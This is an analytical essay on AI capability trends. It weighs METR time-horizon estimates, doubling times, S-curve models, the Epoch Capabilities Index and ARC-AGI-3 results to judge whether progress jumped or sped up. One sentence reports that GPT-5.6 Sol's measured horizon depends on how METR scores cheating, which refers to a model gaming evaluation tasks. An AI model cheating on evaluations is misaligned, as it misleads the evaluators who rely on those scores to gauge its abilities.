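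### The case of Claude Opus 4.6

Lee notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was twice its estimate for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. With a four-month doubling time, two months should lengthen the horizon by a factor of 1.4, from 6 hours to 8.5. The apparent jump above the trend is therefore half a doubling, or two months of ordinary progress.

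METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which includes the 8.5 hours predicted by the trend. If the true horizon were 5 hours, Opus 4.6 would be three quarters of a doubling behind the trend, and if it were 66 hours, the model would be three doublings ahead. This range doesn't account for any error in the estimate for GPT-5.2.

For METR to detect a jump in one model, the model's horizon would have to be about 3.6 times as long as the trend predicts, which is more than seven months of progress in a single release. This estimate assumes that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, in which case the interval's span of 3.7 doublings implies a standard error of about 0.95 doublings.

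Comparing two models on the same tasks is more precise than their separate intervals suggest. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could make horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but it would shift old and new models' horizons together. Uncertainty about individual tasks' human times widened the models' intervals by 14%. A better test would repeatedly draw random sets of tasks from the suite, recalculate both models' horizons each time, and measure how much their ratio varies.

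Checking every release for a jump also produces false alarms. If 15 models are all on trend and each has a 5% chance of looking exceptional, the chance that at least one does is 54%, assuming independent errors. OpenAI's o3 is a stronger candidate for a real jump, because Kwa and colleagues found it above the long-run trend with p = 0.006. But even if all 15 models were on trend, there would be about a 9% chance of at least one result that extreme.

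### Too few long tasks

The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide because METR had few tasks hard enough for it. Of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, only five take a person 16 hours or more. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could change the estimate for Opus 4.6 to something like eight or 20 hours. Those two figures are 1.3 doublings apart, more than twice the apparent jump.

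Adding long tasks is slow and expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs to take part.

Changes in METR's calculations can also matter. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* reports that METR made a correction in March 2026 that shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20%. This is probably why Becker remembered 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 while Lee's article gives 12. A cut of 20% is about a third of a doubling, or nearly six weeks of progress at a four-month doubling time. The correction affects comparisons between neighbouring models less, because it shortened several recent models' horizons at once.

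METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026 with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that it could not reliably measure anything longer with its task suite. Some commentators took this as a sign of a dramatic leap. The cognitive scientist Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that the suite still had plenty of room at 80% success. The 80% horizons are useful for detecting jumps because they are several times shorter and fall where METR has many more tasks.

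Later results give a better test of whether Opus 4.6 departed from the trend. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has a horizon of about a work week, or 40 hours. Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months for the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. Counting back from GPT-6 Astra at that rate, the expected horizon in February is about 10 hours. Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours is only a fifth of a doubling above that.

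The apparent jump nearly disappears once later models are included. This check is rough, because the two suites differ and "about a work week" is imprecise. If Astra's horizon were 30 or 60 hours, the figure for February would be 8 or 16 hours, respectively. METR's June test of GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't help narrow that range, because the model's measured horizon depends too much on how METR scores cheating.

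### Doubling times by period

The trend itself has become steeper. METR's doubling times get shorter as the starting date moves forward:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | 10-fold |

The first three rows come from Time Horizon 1.1, published in January 2026, before the correction. The correction would lengthen the 89-day doubling time by only a few days, because it amounts to a third of a doubling out of about eight in two years.

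The first three periods overlap, which makes it hard to see when the pace changed, but the horizons Lee lists can be used to compare separate periods. From GPT-4 (4 minutes, March 2023) to o1 (40 minutes, December 2024), the horizon doubled every 6.3 months. From o1 to GPT-5 (3 hours, August 2025), it doubled every 3.7 months, and from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, every 3 months. The last figure could be anything from six weeks to eight months, depending on where the true horizon of Opus 4.6 lies in its interval.

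Part of the speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. For models released since 2023, METR calculated a doubling time of 165 days with the original suite and 131 days with the larger one. The new tasks tended to lower the estimates for older models and raise them for recent ones. METR also re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models, leaving out some that were no longer available or had been far from the frontier.

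In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) found a smaller change on the original suite, with a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Greenblatt had seen good arguments for much faster progress that year, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August, because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and training larger models. Progress sped up somewhat, but he saw no very large jumps. This is more informative than a search for jumps in old data, because there were reasons to expect a jump before the results came in.

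Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long barely get harder with length, but this does not explain the speed-up. From GPT-4 to o1, models' horizons rose through most of that range and still took over six months to double. Later models doubled their horizons faster on tasks that do get harder with length, so correcting for this finding would make the speed-up after o1 look larger.

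The faster pace has also lasted. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January figures, estimated growth of about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once spending on reinforcement learning became a sizable share of all spending on computing power and could no longer grow much faster than the total. The doubling time in the November update still corresponds to tenfold growth a year.

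Forecasts made early in 2026 were also too low. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a 24-hour horizon, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Lee assumed that the horizon would double every six or seven months, and so expected models to complete week-long tasks in 2027. If the estimates for Astra are right, the horizon reached about 40 hours in September 2026.

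### An S-shaped alternative

Growth that looks exponential can be the first half of an S-curve, which rises faster and faster until its inflection point and then levels off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted such a curve to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which came out in November 2025:

horizon = *γ* / (1 + e^−(*δ*₁ · release date + *δ*₂))

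Here *γ* is the ceiling, and the other two parameters set the speed and timing of the rise. Ge and colleagues found an inflection point on 6 June 2025, so their curve implies that growth was already slowing. Kwa and colleagues had also tried an S-curve, but its inflection point was far in the future.

Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR fitted its exponential trend by minimising squared errors in the horizon's logarithm. With the horizon in minutes, a 50% error on GPT-4's four-minute horizon adds 4 to the total squared error, while a 10% error on a three-hour horizon adds 324. The latest few models therefore largely determine the S-curve. The S-curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve, but Ge and colleagues warn that this comparison isn't fair because the curves were optimised for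 different measures.

An inflection point near the end of a fitted S-curve's data is also only weak evidence of a slowdown. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), a paper on forecasting, explains that fitted S-curves tend to have an inflection point near the present whether or not growth is about to slow, and that nobody can reliably estimate the inflection point in advance.

Later models do not fit the simple S-curve. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR measured time horizons of 92 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 137 minutes for GPT-5 that August, so an inflection point around then would imply a ceiling of roughly four hours, a tenth of a work week. Even the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is above that, at five hours.

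Ge and colleagues also propose a model with two components. One is a language model's basic ability, and the other is reasoning, the ability to work through intermediate steps before answering, which developers began to train explicitly with OpenAI's o1 in 2024:

horizon = *γ*₁ · base · (1 + *γ*₂ · reasoning)

In Ge and colleagues' model, basic ability and reasoning each follow an S-curve. Because the two are multiplied, reasoning can keep the product growing after basic ability has levelled off. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points can look exponential for a long time before it flattens after the last one. Their fit places the inflection point for basic ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. Their projection stays close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026 and then flattens.

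Only models released since July can test this version, and the first results count against it. METR's original trend, doubling every 207 days from o3's 92 minutes, would have reached about eight hours by September 2026. A horizon of about 40 hours is five times as long, so progress has been faster than even the exponential forecast that Ge and colleagues doubted.

Part of the difference could come from the newer suite's estimated task durations. Growth could also still flatten later. Ge and colleagues wanted to show only that a plateau was plausible, and they acknowledge that the data alone can't rule out either view. Their model also gives a reason to expect changes of pace, because if progress comes from a succession of techniques, growth can speed up when a new one arrives and slow down when developers have exhausted it.

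### A broader index

The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't depend on METR's few long tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. One benchmark can't separate models that all score near zero or near the maximum, so the method joins many benchmarks with a formula much like METR's:

log-odds of score = *α* · (*C* − *D*)

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker from stronger models. Fitting these values together puts models on one scale even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests. The size of a step on that scale depends on the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape.

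In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reports that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Naam's rule of thumb is that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, which would mean that the doubling time fell from seven and a half months to four. METR's 50% horizons show a similar change.

This supports a real change of pace, but perhaps not in every kind of work. In another analysis, Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, the main targets of reinforcement learning. It found none on WeirdML V2, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems without external tools. However, WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed an acceleration.

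The index shows no large jump in 2026. In Epoch AI's figures, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra thirteen months later, or about 16 points a year. iXBT reports that scores on OpenAI's internal version of the index have risen at almost the same pace, 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. Marcus cites a chart by Naam in which Mythos is also close to the index's trend.

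METR's study of Anthropic shows how hard it is to tell a single jump from a faster pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on the company's own benchmark index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi acknowledges that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same pace before and after, but argues that adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes that interpretation untenable.

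These extra models are the kind of evidence needed because they show whether growth returned to its old rate after Mythos. However, outsiders cannot verify most of this evidence because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report. METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration.

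Anthropic's pace could nearly double while Epoch's index rises only slightly faster than before. Epoch's trend follows the best public model from any company, so Anthropic's acceleration might partly come from catching up with or overtaking competitors. It could also have occurred in models the company had not yet released.

### Cybersecurity tasks and ARC-AGI-3

Two narrower series have moved faster than the broad index. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, tracks how well models do on cybersecurity tasks. Its article *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that two models released in 2026 exceeded the earlier trend.

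Near-zero scores among earlier models are unlikely to explain the two departures, since those models succeeded often enough for the institute to estimate a trend. The choice of tasks is a more likely explanation, because cyberattacks, like programs, are easy to check automatically and so suit reinforcement learning. The institute could rule out better scaffolds or larger computing budgets as causes by running older models under the same conditions. Even if both departures from the trend are real, they are so close together that they could be either a jump or the start of faster progress.

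The largest recent rise is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, all of which people can solve. The foundation's published results include two for GPT-6 Astra with different harnesses, which is another word for scaffolds:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | −5.3 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | −0.8 |
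| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% | 0.5 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, harness with OpenAI's context management | 99.9% | 6.9 |

The low starting point doesn't explain how fast scores rose, though a score of 0.5% could hide a good deal of earlier progress. Log-odds rose by about 13 a year from March to July, and by about 12 a year from July to September, when scores were far from zero. METR's results imply a gain of 1.2 to 1.9 a year. This comparison is rough because an ARC-AGI-3 score is not necessarily a success rate, but the best models still went from near zero to over 60% in less than six months.

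On the same day, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that had features designed by OpenAI. That difference is 6.4 in log-odds, more than the 5.8 that standard scores had gained in the six months since March. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare models. A chart that placed 99.9% next to the earlier scores would show a leap that came partly from the harness.

Even with the standard harness, these results are better evidence that models went quickly from failing to succeeding than that they departed from a trend. ARC-AGI-3 came out in March, so there was no earlier trend for Opus 5 or Astra to depart from. The choice of tasks clearly matters too, since Epoch's much broader index rose at close to its usual pace during the year in which these scores rose sharply.
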